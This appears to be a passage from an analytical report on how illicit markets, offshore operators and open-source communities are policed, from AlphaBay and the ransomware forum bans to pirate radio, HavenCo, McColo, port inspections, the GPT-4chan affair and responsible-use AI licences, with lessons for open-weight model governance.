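*Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* (Andrei and Veltri, 2025) examined more than 1.1 million reviews from AlphaBay, a drug market that police shut down in 2017. On average, 97.7 percent of a seller's reviews were positive. The study counted a sale as fraudulent if the review contained a word such as "scammer", and found about 21 percent fewer such reports when the buyer had used escrow. Sellers chose whether to offer escrow, so some of the difference may arise because honest sellers were more willing to wait for their money. Elaborate vocabulary and a cheerful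 tone in product descriptions, which any seller could write, were associated with more reports of fraud.

Deposits affect c instead. A seller leaves money with the site, which uses it to compensate anyone he cheats. If he abandons his name, he loses the deposit. This is the bond that Friedman and Resnick described, and it needs an administrator whom both sides trust to hold the money and settle disputes.

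Such judges can be poor. Darkode was an invitation-only forum for skilled cybercriminals, and someone leaked four years of its discussions. Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, read all 160 disputes in its section for complaints about "scammers". The most common accusation was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. Only 23.1 percent of the disputes reached a clear outcome, though the leak excludes any complaints members made privately. In the diamond trade, by contrast, a compulsory procedure settled most complaints.

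An unresolved accusation could still warn other members, who often worked out that a scammer had returned under a new nickname. One person faced six complaints under five linked identities. Darkode had only a few hundred members, and in a group that small, starting over under a new name takes more than registering it. Guests and people of unknown status received more than 83 percent of the accusations, so the distrusted newcomers may have been the riskiest people to deal with.

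### Cashing in a good name

Escrow protects the buyer from the seller by having the market's administrators hold the payment, but they are also anonymous and can steal it. In an exit scam, a trader or a whole market uses the trust it has earned to collect as much money as possible and then vanishes. A seller can do this by taking advance payment for orders he never sends.

In mid-March 2015 the drug market Evolution stopped letting users withdraw their money and blamed technical difficulties. Within a week the site was offline, and its administrators had taken about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth some $34 million. According to Eschenbaum and Liebert, traders had known Evolution for its stability and professionalism, and discussions from the time suggest that they took two or three days to realise what was happening.

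A good reputation had made the theft larger, because people leave more money with a market they trust. In the condition for honesty, g grows along with r. The weight on the future, δ, also matters a great deal, because most of these markets closed quickly and an administrator who expects a police raid has little reason to protect next year's commissions. Friedman and Resnick's result does not cover this case, because the players in their model do not know when they will leave. Someone who chooses when to leave can cheat just beforehand, when losing his name would do him almost no harm.

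The theft hardly interrupted the trade, and Evolution's sellers quickly moved to Agora. Agora's administrators closed it that August over security concerns, after warning users in advance. A departing administrator can therefore behave decently, but users cannot force him to.

### The ransomware bans of 2021

Ratings, escrow and deposits protect people who trade on the site. In May 2021, two crime forums adopted a rule that, at least on paper, mainly benefited people who didn't use the forums.

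Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gangs that develop it often recruit "affiliates", who break into companies, use the software and keep a share of the ransom. In May 2021 an attack by a gang called DarkSide shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. DarkSide and the other major gangs had advertised for affiliates on a leading Russian-language forum, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021). On May 13 the forum banned advertisements for affiliate programmes and for the sale or rental of ransomware, and another large Russian-language forum did the same the next day. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* lists the English-language RaidForums as the third, but that forum's administrator later said its announcement had been a joke.

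Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the first forum's administrator complained of "too much publicity" and said the word ransomware had become "dangerous and toxic". He also objected that the Kremlin's spokesman now had to make excuses to the Americans, according to the security company Flashpoint (2021). Dissent (2021) published a clumsy translation of the other forum's notice in *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads*. In it, the forum called the activity "not pleasant to us", but the first reason it gave was that ransomware attracted a lot of attention. These sources don't quote either administrator mentioning the victims.

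Forums had reacted to police attention before. In 2016 a hacker published the code behind Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had knocked large parts of the internet offline. According to The Record, the forum where he posted it banned advertisements for such attacks a few days later to stay out of the FBI's investigation.

The first Russian-language forum kept enforcing debts between ransomware criminals after its ban. DarkSide had left a deposit of 23 bitcoins with the forum, worth more than a million dollars at that month's prices. On May 14 a hacker filed a claim against DarkSide, saying that a company he had broken into had paid the ransom but DarkSide had shut down without giving him his 80 percent. The administrator opened compensation proceedings and invited other claims. Under the forum's rules, Dissent reports, claimants would share the deposit in proportion to their losses,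 but Colonial's customers and the company that had paid the ransom had no such procedure.

### What the bans changed

At first the forums enforced the bans fairly seriously. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors them, found a few months later that moderators had deleted all the old recruitment threads and were removing most new ones. They had also banned several gangs, including DarkSide, after the complaint that it had cheated a partner, and REvil, after its large attack on the software company Kaseya. Banning REvil comes closest to punishing a gang for harming outsiders, though the attack had also brought the sort of attention the forums wanted to avoid.

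Advertisers soon learned to leave out the word "ransomware" and say they were looking for "pentesters", a term for people who test a company's defences, normally with its permission. When other members objected that one such post broke the ban, the advertiser replied that it had nothing to do with ransomware, and the moderators let it stand. About a year after the bans, ReliaQuest saw "almost no compliance" and suggested that the administrators might mainly want to be able to deny knowledge of the trade, which the removal of most of the incriminating words would help them do.

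Under the restriction, gangs could no longer describe their software or the terms they offered. An established gang could rely on its name, but a new one found it hard to stand out. The ban thus made it harder to build a reputation, which hurt new gangs more than those that had done the most damage. DarkSide had publicly called the second forum's ban the "correct solution".

Other gangs, including Avaddon, planned to take on new partners only through referrals, according to Flashpoint. In July 2021 someone founded RAMP, a forum devoted to ransomware, in direct response to the bans, and several of the largest gangs joined. RAMP lost much of its activity in 2022, after its owner quarrelled with one gang and another gang closed down. Some of its advertisers probably went back to the forums that had banned them.

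There is little sign that the forums' bans on ransomware content reduced the number of attacks. Computer Weekly's *Initial access brokers unaffected by ransomware content bans* reported that advertisements for access to company networks, which ransomware gangs need, increased in the second quarter of 2021. The bans covered only half of that quarter, so the figure is weak evidence by itself, but ReliaQuest also saw ransomware attacks grow over the following year. Attacks might have grown even faster without the bans. The effect of the bans is also hard to separate from that of American pressure, which DarkSide blamed for its closure, although the US government denied any part in it.

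RAMP recovered and remained a major meeting place until the FBI seized it in January 2026. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) describes how the gangs then scattered again. Some went to a new forum that admits only people who can show a record on other crime forums or pay $450, which is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee in practice. Others chose a forum that asks for little more than a username. Some users wanted the forum that introduced the first ban in 2021 to lift it and take over RAMP's business. The administrators refused, and Rapid7 thinks they were probably still trying to avoid police attention.

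## Pirate radio, HavenCo, McColo and foreign-flagged ships: pressure on offshore operators

Roy Bates, a former British army major, painted his name in large white letters on the side of an abandoned anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Unlike people on crime forums, who stay out of the law's reach by hiding their names, he was known to the authorities. They also knew where to find him, but the platform was outside Britain's territorial waters, which then ended three miles from shore. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2012) tells his story in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*.

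Someone who lives on an offshore platform still has to get food, fuel and spare parts from people on land. Those suppliers may stop dealing with him because a government orders them to, or for reasons of their own. A government order can cover every supplier in a country at once, but it has much less force abroad. A firm that refuses on its own can do so across borders, though other firms can still supply him.

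### Offshore radio and the 1967 Act

In the early 1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played little pop music. Radio Caroline began broadcasting from a ship off Essex in March 1964, and other "pirate" stations followed on ships and disused wartime forts. The National Archives' *August 14 1967 midnight showdown pop pirates* (2017) cites a Gallup poll estimate that more than six million adults, about a third of those within range, listened to Caroline in its first three weeks. Advertising funded the stations, and Grimmelmann cites an estimate that Radio London earned over £1 million from it in 1966.

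Outsiders had more reason to complain about the pirate stations than listeners and advertisers did. Tony Benn, the minister responsible for the airwaves, said the stations interfered with foreign broadcasters and ships' radio. He told Parliament that in February 1965 a lightship could not send an urgent report for about half an hour, partly because a pirate station was blocking one of its two frequencies. Johnnie Walker, a Caroline disc jockey, later dismissed such claims as government spin. Benn also accused the stations of stealing the work of musicians and record companies. The record industry's international federation opposed the pirates too, but promoters kept sending the stations advance copies of new records, since airplay probably helped sales.

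Ordinary prosecution was enough to close stations that were too near the shore. Bates's first station, Radio Essex, stood on a fort a mile and a half from the coast. Magistrates fined him £100 in November 1966, and he closed it at Christmas. Radio City and Radio 390, also on forts, closed the following year after losing in court.

Parliament passed the *Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* to deal with the others. It banned British subjects from operating a transmitter on the high seas and banned anyone in Britain from helping. It became an offence to provide a ship, repair a transmitter, hire a crew, ferry people to a station, or deliver anything for the "sustentation or comfort" of those on board, including food. The Act also covered supplying records, performing, advertising and publishing programme times. Suppliers were guilty only if they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe,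 what the station was doing, and boatmen could still rescue people in distress. The maximum penalty was two years in prison.

The Act treated advertising as taking place both where the station made the broadcast and wherever people received it, so a company could not avoid British law just by buying its airtime abroad.

Ten stations were on the air at the height of the boom in 1966. *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*, an enthusiasts' history, traces what became of each. Besides the three on forts, five closed in the last few weeks before the Act took effect at midnight on August 14. Radio 227 went off the air without warning. Radio 355, which shared its ship, closed because its contract with Wijsmuller, a Dutch company that crewed and serviced the vessel, was about to expire. Its managers saw no point in renewing it for a few more days of legal broadcasting.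 Radio London had always said it would carry on, but its sales company could not find enough international advertisers, or British ones prepared to break the law, and the station closed nine hours before the deadline. Radio Scotland and Radio 270 closed at midnight.

Only Caroline's two ships kept broadcasting. Most of their disc jockeys left, but replacements arrived almost at once. Don Allen, a Canadian, could stay legally because the ban on working at sea applied only to British subjects. Johnnie Walker stayed even though it applied to him. Disc jockeys were much easier to replace than advertisers, because a young man who wanted to play records might risk prosecution, but a company selling its products in British shops had far more to lose.

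Caroline exploited a gap in the Act, which did not cover foreigners who ran a station with foreign supplies. It got its crews and supplies from the Netherlands, where helping a pirate station was still legal. But Caroline had little income left, and its Dutch bills became harder to pay when Britain devalued the pound in November 1967. *Part Nine* of a history on the same enthusiasts' website reports that the station's debt to Wijsmuller reached £70,000. On March 3, 1968, less than seven months after the Act took effect, the company towed both ships away, and they ended up impounded in Amsterdam.

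Wijsmuller did this because it wanted its money, not because any law required it. Parliament had cut off most of the station's income, and a private creditor outside Parliament's control then took the station off the air.

Other governments gradually closed the neighbouring supply bases. The Irish parliament passed the *Broadcasting (Offences) Act* in August 1968, and the Dutch passed a similar law in 1974. Caroline had returned before the Dutch law, in September 1972, according to offshoreradio.info's *The Wet And Wild History Of Radio Caroline* (2023). Grimmelmann agrees that the British Act drove most of the pirates off the air, but writes that Caroline broadcast from ships for another two decades.

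The British government also gave listeners an alternative. On September 30, 1967, the BBC launched Radio 1, a pop music station, and several of the pirates' disc jockeys joined it. It is therefore hard to say how much the Act achieved by itself. If the BBC had kept playing light entertainment, more advertisers and investors might have looked for ways to return to offshore radio.

The method works best against a business with large costs and a visible source of income. Someone who alters an AI model as a hobby and gives it away has neither, so a law against advertising on the download page would hardly matter to them.

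### HavenCo: a data haven with ten customers

Bates moved his radio equipment to Roughs Tower, the platform seven miles out, but never resumed broadcasting. In September 1967 he declared it the independent Principality of Sealand, with himself as prince. The following year his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship that was working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son with firearms offences and lost, because the court held that the firearms law did not apply beyond territorial waters. Officials then decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and left him alone. Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987 and has since maintained that Sealand is within its jurisdiction, but it has never tried to enforce that claim.

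In 2000 a group of Americans led by Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey started HavenCo, which rented space on the platform for computer servers. It was to be a "data haven" where customers could keep material illegal in their own countries. The founders distrusted governments and believed that the internet could put free speech beyond their control, but HavenCo's rules still banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. The founders thought revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

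HavenCo's data had to reach the rest of the world through somebody else's network. The company had planned redundant links to several countries, but the cable connection to England was late, and then the provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. HavenCo relied instead on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection, and attackers sometimes kept the company offline for days by flooding the link with traffic.

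Staff were just as scarce. Hastings and his wife Jo, another founder, left by the end of the first summer. Lackey stayed, but the company was so disorganised, and spent so much time on the press, that it lost track of enquiries from potential customers. The tower that supposedly housed the servers was never full of them, and there was no nitrogen, although reporters wrote about machine rooms that HavenCo would fill with the gas to keep out intruders.

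HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that hosting there cost ten times as much as on land. The company could cover its day-to-day costs, but not the large payments it had promised the Bates family.

Grimmelmann explains HavenCo's lack of customers with the example of a company that stores its email on Sealand to keep it from the courts. The company still has managers and offices elsewhere, and a judge there can order the managers to produce the email and jail them if they refuse. Moving the servers protects a business only if its people and property move too, and the Sealand platform had no room for them.

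Gambling companies had a related problem with payments. They needed to set up a company in a country to take money from players there, and they then usually bought their hosting there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

Others had cheaper options. The Tibetan government in exile, the one customer HavenCo publicly confirmed, later moved to a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough. Gambling sites restricted by American law could use servers in Europe, and people could publish speech banned in Europe from servers in America. Professional criminals could rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card. People sharing music or films illegally used peer-to-peer networks, in which each user's computer passes files to others. Open-weight models resemble those networks more than they resemble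 HavenCo.

HavenCo also depended on the Bates family. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand by buying DVDs legally and showing each copy to one customer at a time. An American court had already ruled against a similar service for music. The family turned him down, partly because it feared that the United States would put pressure on Britain, and Britain on Sealand. Neither government had to intervene. Michael Bates, who by then ran Sealand, also thought that hosting unlicensed films would make it look less like a responsible country.

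Lackey decided to leave, and that November the family agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. He says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates disputes this and says he too put a great deal into HavenCo for almost nothing. Like the users whom Evolution's administrators robbed, Lackey had chosen a place where no court could easily help him. If he had sued, a court would probably have had to decide whether Sealand was a sovereign state, and he expected it to rule that it was not, which would have destroyed whatever value the business had left.

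Under the family's control, HavenCo adopted rules much like those of an ordinary host, including a ban on copyright infringement. Its website went offline in 2008.

Two other legal scholars, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, had blamed HavenCo's failure on governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann thinks their account is incomplete and that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little", because it relied on Sealand to keep promises that nobody could enforce. Both explanations have some merit, but the order of events suggests that commercial failure came first. Few customers had a use for HavenCo, so it could not pay its debts, and that gave the family so much power over it. Britain could probably have cut the company off but never had to try. An AI lab on a platform would face similar trouble with banks and customers, and it would also need chips or rented computing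 power, which governments have tried to control directly.

### McColo: two firms disconnect a spam host

HavenCo had banned spam when sending it was generally legal. By 2008, a large share of the world's spam depended on McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. McColo was well within reach of American law, but the criminals who used its servers were harder to find.

Spammers used botnets, which are networks of ordinary computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. These computers take instructions from a few controlling servers. McColo hosted those servers for six major botnets, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. If the controlling servers go offline, the computers stay infected but sit idle until the criminals regain contact with them.

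Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, says that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. McColo stayed online until Brian Krebs, a Washington Post journalist, took evidence gathered by security companies to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two firms that connected it to the rest of the internet. Both disconnected it on November 11, 2008, according to Linux Magazine's *Silicon Valley Spam-Slinger Knocked out Cold*.

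A reporter, not a court, prompted this private refusal. Spam recipients had no part in the two firms' business with McColo, and their annoyance had not been enough to end it. Once a national newspaper was asking questions, the firms probably worried about their own reputations. It also helped that McColo had only two providers. If it had used ten in ten countries, Krebs would have needed to persuade them all.

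Spam fell sharply, but estimates differ. IronPort, a security company owned by Cisco, reported a worldwide drop of up to 75 percent the next day. IronPort measured about 58 percent less spam that Thursday than on Monday, according to Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate*. eWeek's *Spam* gives estimates of 50 to 75 percent from different sources.

Email users benefited less than one would expect from these numbers. Richard Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* studied email arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider in October and November 2008. It confirmed the drop in spam but found that the drop disproportionately affected some of the improvised methods that providers used to detect spam. Much of the spam that disappeared had apparently been easy to block. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) notes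 that some of these methods became less effective afterwards.

Suppose, for example, that a provider receives 100 spam messages, 60 of them from botnets controlled through McColo. Its filters stop 59 of those 60 but only 30 of the other 40, so 11 messages reach customers. Without McColo, incoming spam falls by 60 percent, but the number of messages reaching customers falls only from 11 to 10.

The filtering company Cloudmark told The Register (2008) that the shutdown had hit minor spammers but not the biggest ones, and that the volume of spam it saw had changed little. Cloudmark served some of the largest internet providers, which skilled spammers had most reason to target, so its figures and IronPort's may both have been right for their own customers. In *McColo and SPAM*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, Paul Kelly (2008) described a dramatic decrease at his Irish hosting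 company. Another operator, whose system received more than two million messages a day, had seen no decrease.

In early December, more than three weeks after the disconnection, Kelly wrote that spam at his company was gradually coming back but had not returned to its old level. Symantec, another security company, later reported that spam was back to its volume before the shutdown, and eWeek called the benefit relatively short-lived.

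Computerworld reported signs that within days the criminals had begun moving servers and web addresses to other hosting companies. But they could no longer use infected computers that still looked for instructions at McColo's addresses. Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect many more computers with software that did not depend on McColo, which would mean a new wave of malicious email and hacked websites. The shutdown temporarily reduced spam, but it probably also led to some people's computers being infected. Spamhaus also assumed that it had disrupted any police investigations into McColo's customers.

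Radio Caroline needed more than four years to return after Wijsmuller took its ships. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric only cut McColo's connection, so the spammers who had used it kept their skills and could rent another server.

### Foreign-flagged ships: inspection at the port

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country where its owner registers it, and that country has the main responsibility for checking its safety. An owner can often choose a country that does little checking. But a cargo ship has to enter ports to do business, and in port it is on another state's territory, so that state's government can inspect it without a supplier's help or the flag state's permission.

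After a series of accidents in the late twentieth century, maritime authorities began to coordinate these inspections. PortEconomics' *Port State Control inspections in the EU* describes the Paris Memorandum of 1982 as the first of several regional agreements meant to fight substandard shipping. Inspectors check foreign ships against international safety rules and can detain a seriously defective ship until its owner repairs it. The Paris system now rates each ship's risk using factors such as its type and age, the records of its flag and operator, and the results of earlier inspections. Inspectors visit riskier ships more often, so registering a ship under a flag with a bad record may lead to more inspections in the ports where it does business.

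The risk of detention is moderate for an average ship. RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg* counts more than 77,400 inspections worldwide in 2025. Over half found at least one deficiency, but only 3.6 percent led to detention, and a detained ship lost 5.6 days on average. The expected loss is therefore about five hours per inspection, though it would be much higher for a ship in poor condition.

Inspections seem to get shipowners to fix deficiencies. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish maritime authority between 1996 and 2001. A ship's age, type and flag helped predict how it would do in an inspection. In 874 cases where inspectors examined the same ship again, they reported 63 percent fewer deficiencies than at the previous inspection.

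Part of that improvement may have other causes. If inspectors pick a ship when it is in unusually bad condition, it will tend to look better the next time anyway. Comparing repeated inspections also leaves out ships that never came back. If the worst owners sent their ships to other countries after a bad inspection, the remaining ships would look safer even though nobody had repaired the ones that left.

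Fewer deficiencies should mean fewer accidents, but this is harder to measure, because serious accidents are rare and ships have become safer for other reasons too. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, say that port inspections played a major role in the general fall in accidents over the preceding decade. Their data, from 42,000 inspections by 18 countries around the Indian Ocean, concern deficiencies, so their statement about accidents is a reasonable judgement more than a measured result.

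*On ship Detentions* (2023) finds that owners might also continue to evade the rules when shipping markets boom, hoping that inspectors will miss the deficiencies. This only partly fits the condition for honesty from the merchant example. A boom increases the gain from neglect by making it more expensive to take a ship out of service for repairs, but it also raises the cost of spending 5.6 days in detention. Evasion becomes more attractive only if owners think inspectors are unlikely to catch them, or if the repairs would take longer than a detention.

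More recent figures are difficult to interpret. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* cites a paper by the safety company Survitec, which found that detentions rose by about 70 percent over five years while the number of inspections stayed flat. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have become stricter. Most of the detained ships had been caught only once, so a small group of repeat offenders does not explain the increase. One detention may usually be enough to make an owner comply, but some owners may instead have sold the ship or changed its route.

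A shipowner who wants to avoid inspectors has to give up trade through the ports they inspect, and the regional agreements leave fewer ports without inspections. Governments with large markets have similar leverage over foreign AI labs that want to do business there, although a lab can publish its weights without going through a comparable checkpoint.

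## GPT-4chan and responsible-use licences: policing by the open-source community

Developers who want people to use a model usually upload its weights to a public site, where other developers can see them and object. In June 2022, many AI researchers objected to GPT-4chan, a model made by Yannic Kilcher. He was easy to identify because he was an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel that explained new papers. If peer disapproval can restrain developers, it should have had a good chance of restraining him.

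Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. He then used the model to run nine bots that posed as people on the same board. They wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022). The total passed 30,000 within a few days, according to The Gradient (2022), which gives the fullest account of the affair. On June 3 Kilcher released a video about the experiment. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try it, but he did not release the bots' code.

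### Hugging Face changes its mind

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical imaging researcher in Adelaide, alerted Hugging Face to the model the same day. Medical researchers often have to describe their project and sign an agreement before they can get sensitive data. In *Decision to Post*, a thread that KCramer opened on the model's page, Oakden-Rayner proposed a similar system for models that could cause harm.

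The company at first decided to keep the model available. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in the thread that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he thought the model could help researchers study toxic speech and find weaknesses in existing tests. He required that Kilcher's video and documentation warn clearly about the model and that visitors no longer be able to try it on its Hugging Face page. Other users replied that this missed the main danger, because anyone with the weights could generate abuse automatically and in bulk. They asked the company to take the weights down until it had a way to restrict access.

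On June 7, after more than 1,000 downloads, Hugging Face rushed out a "gate" that limited access to the model, according to Fortune (2022). Soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. By then the model had more than 1,400 downloads. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later said the company should probably have asked him to wait until the gate was ready.

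When a user complained in the thread that the download no longer worked, Aspie96 posted links to copies of the files on GitHub and the Internet Archive. The archive's record, *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022), is timestamped shortly before two in the morning on June 7, so this copy probably predates the gate. *GPT-4chan*, a help page for text-generation-webui, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer, mentioned the shutdown and listed two versions to download elsewhere. Hugging Face had made the model less convenient to get, but people could still find it if they looked.

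### The letter and the defence

On June 21 Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the model. By July 5 it had 360 signatures, including those of the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff at Google, Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had posted tens of thousands of messages without revealing that a bot had written them. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes them calling this "a clear example of irresponsible practice".

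The signatories also admitted that AI researchers had no shared norms for releasing models responsibly, so they were partly creating a norm by censuring someone for breaking it. They named no further penalty, and Hugging Face had blocked the downloads two weeks earlier. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted release, but thought a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

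Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that adding abuse to a board already full of it hurt nobody, and he repeatedly asked his critics to name one concrete harm that earlier models could not have caused. His research argument was that GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and he wanted others to be able to reproduce the result.

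The research argument was weak. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account and had criticised Kilcher at the time, pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. Fine-tuning may just have made GPT-4chan's answers more random. Kilcher's request for evidence of harm was fair, and his critics did not identify anyone who had been harmed. But that lack of evidence was a poor reason to publish the weights, because nobody could recall the copies if harm emerged later.

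### What the condemnation cost

Kilcher's video, which carried no advertisements, had 143,000 views within about ten days, making it the fifth most popular on his channel. His Hugging Face profile was still online in November 2026 and still listed GPT-4chan among his models. It also listed a later upload called "totally-harmless-model", a paper from April 2023, and his membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. He may have lost invitations or friends, which a profile would not show, but he kept his account, his audience and at least some collaborators.

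The whole field knew what Kilcher had done, so q in the merchant example's condition for honesty was close to 1. The deterrent was still small because the people who condemned him controlled little of what he stood to lose. He depended more on his viewers, who seem to have enjoyed the video.

After Oakden-Rayner criticised GPT-4chan, strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Unlike a merchant before the private judge, she could not expect damages, and the abuse gave other researchers a reason to keep quiet.

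Some signs suggest that the affair influenced later developers. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the pseudonymous developer v2ray wrote that for a long time after GPT-4chan, nobody had made a serious fine-tuned model from 4chan posts. The condemnation may have put people off, or perhaps few people wanted such a model. v2ray then made two, leaving out posts from /pol/, and the weights of the larger one, *GPT4chan-24B*, were still on Hugging Face in April 2026.

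A group called frzr-labs did go back to /pol/, training its model *Yotsuba* on more than two million threads. It says it gives the weights only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams. The licence forbids posting the model's output in public or sending it to anyone who hasn't agreed to receive it. These restrictions are close to what Oakden-Rayner had proposed, and they prohibit what Kilcher had done. However, the group also offers the model on its public website, so the restrictions do more to limit access to the weights than to protect the public from the output. Yotsuba's TruthfulQA score fell by almost eight points after the training, which is further reason to doubt that 4chan data makes models more truthful.

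### A deepfake project that refused to help

Kilcher's critics had no ongoing relationship with him that they could end. The leaders of an open-source project have a little more influence over their users, because users often need their technical help. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. According to a 2019 study they cite, 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

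The project's leaders published a statement against such uses and banned people who asked for help with them. A convincing deepfake took a lot of manual work, so losing access to advice could be a real obstacle. But the ban affected only people who were open about their plans. As one leader said of those who misused the software, "they're not going to tell us". Another sometimes discovered pornographic uses from the crash reports the program sent him. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him improve the software.

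The leaders considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify fakes. They decided against both mainly because the project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, change it, and share the changed version on the same terms. Any competent programmer could delete a filter and publish the result as a separate project, known as a fork. One leader feared that everyone would then move to the fork, where no moderators would discourage abuse.

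One participant was more optimistic about restrictions. He said most people who want to make pornography know little about the software and "just want the end result", so even a removable filter would stop many of them. He was right that most lack the skills to remove a filter, but they don't need those skills if a single programmer publishes an unrestricted version that is easy to find. The same applies to open-weight models, where one person can remove the safeguards and everyone else can download the modified version.

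The leaders had also chosen the GPL themselves when they rewrote the code. By the time of the interviews, they could not change it without the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Widder and colleagues found that members treated the freedom to use software for any purpose as a fact of nature, and one leader who complained about his lack of control had helped to choose the licence.

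Some of the community's self-discipline came from a powerful supplier's pressure, as with De Beers and the diamond exchanges. After news reports linked the project to pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub made visitors log in to see it, and Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statement was a response to this treatment, and he adopted a code of conduct partly to get GitHub to remove the login requirement. Members complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and had apparently not faced the same restrictions.

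Members also had their own reasons. Several spoke sincerely about consent, and those who made deepfakes for a living wanted to rid their trade of its bad reputation. But these were eleven volunteers from a project that Widder and colleagues chose for its public stand on ethics, and nobody measured how much abuse the bans prevented.

Open code protected the people who used it. One member recalled a closed deepfake app with a hidden cryptocurrency miner, which outsiders would probably have noticed if they could have read the code. Widder and colleagues observe that this openness exposes faults in the software but not what people do with it. It therefore helps enforce norms that protect the software's users, but doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a stranger's video.

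### Licences that forbid uses

A responsible AI licence, or RAIL, allows others to use, alter and share a model, except for listed purposes such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Anyone who shares a version must keep the restrictions attached, much as the GPL requires anyone who shares software covered by it to pass on the same freedoms. The BigScience research collaboration released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. Meta's licence for its Llama models also lists forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise such licences as open source, because its definition rules out restrictions on particular fields of use.

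If someone breaks a licence's terms, normally only the developer who granted it can sue. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why even the developer may struggle. A copyright licence can bind people who never clicked "agree", since without it they would have no right to copy the work. But copyright requires a human author, and a court might decide that weights, produced by an automatic process, have none. The developer would then have to rely on a contract. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who downloads a copy from another site may never see them at all. Once developers have published their weights, they also have few ways of finding out what people do with them.

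A person harmed by the misuse of a model is not a party to its licence. Someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake may be able to use privacy or criminal law, but usually can't sue under the licence. The developer can, but has little to gain from an expensive lawsuit on a stranger's behalf.

Often a model's licence contains no safety restriction to break. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which left Audnai free to strip out the safeguards. The Chinese company Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it released most of them under the Apache licence, which grants broad rights without such conditions. Chae and colleagues found that the models' pages don't mention the policy.

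### How often restrictions disappear

About a fifth of models have restrictions of this kind. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues classified the licences of 605,367 models and found that 19 percent had AI-specific licences, which often restrict use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 21.2 percent had a use policy, while 61.4 percent had permissive licences such as MIT or Apache. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with use restrictions in their licences have been gaining share of downloads over those without.

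Restrictions can disappear when someone fine-tunes a model and uploads the new version. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences in 320,065 pairs of a model and its direct descendant. The licence differed in 15 percent of pairs, mostly shifting from company licences and RAILs towards permissive and copyleft ones (copyleft licences, like the GPL, require derivatives to keep the same terms). Google's Gemma licence forbids sexually explicit chatbots and requires anyone who shares an altered model to include the agreement. When developers replaced it, they most often chose Apache or MIT, which have neither condition.

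The 15 percent is an average over all licences and includes harmless switches from one permissive licence to another, so developers may drop restrictive terms more or less often. The figure also depends on what developers wrote on the model's page, which may be wrong.
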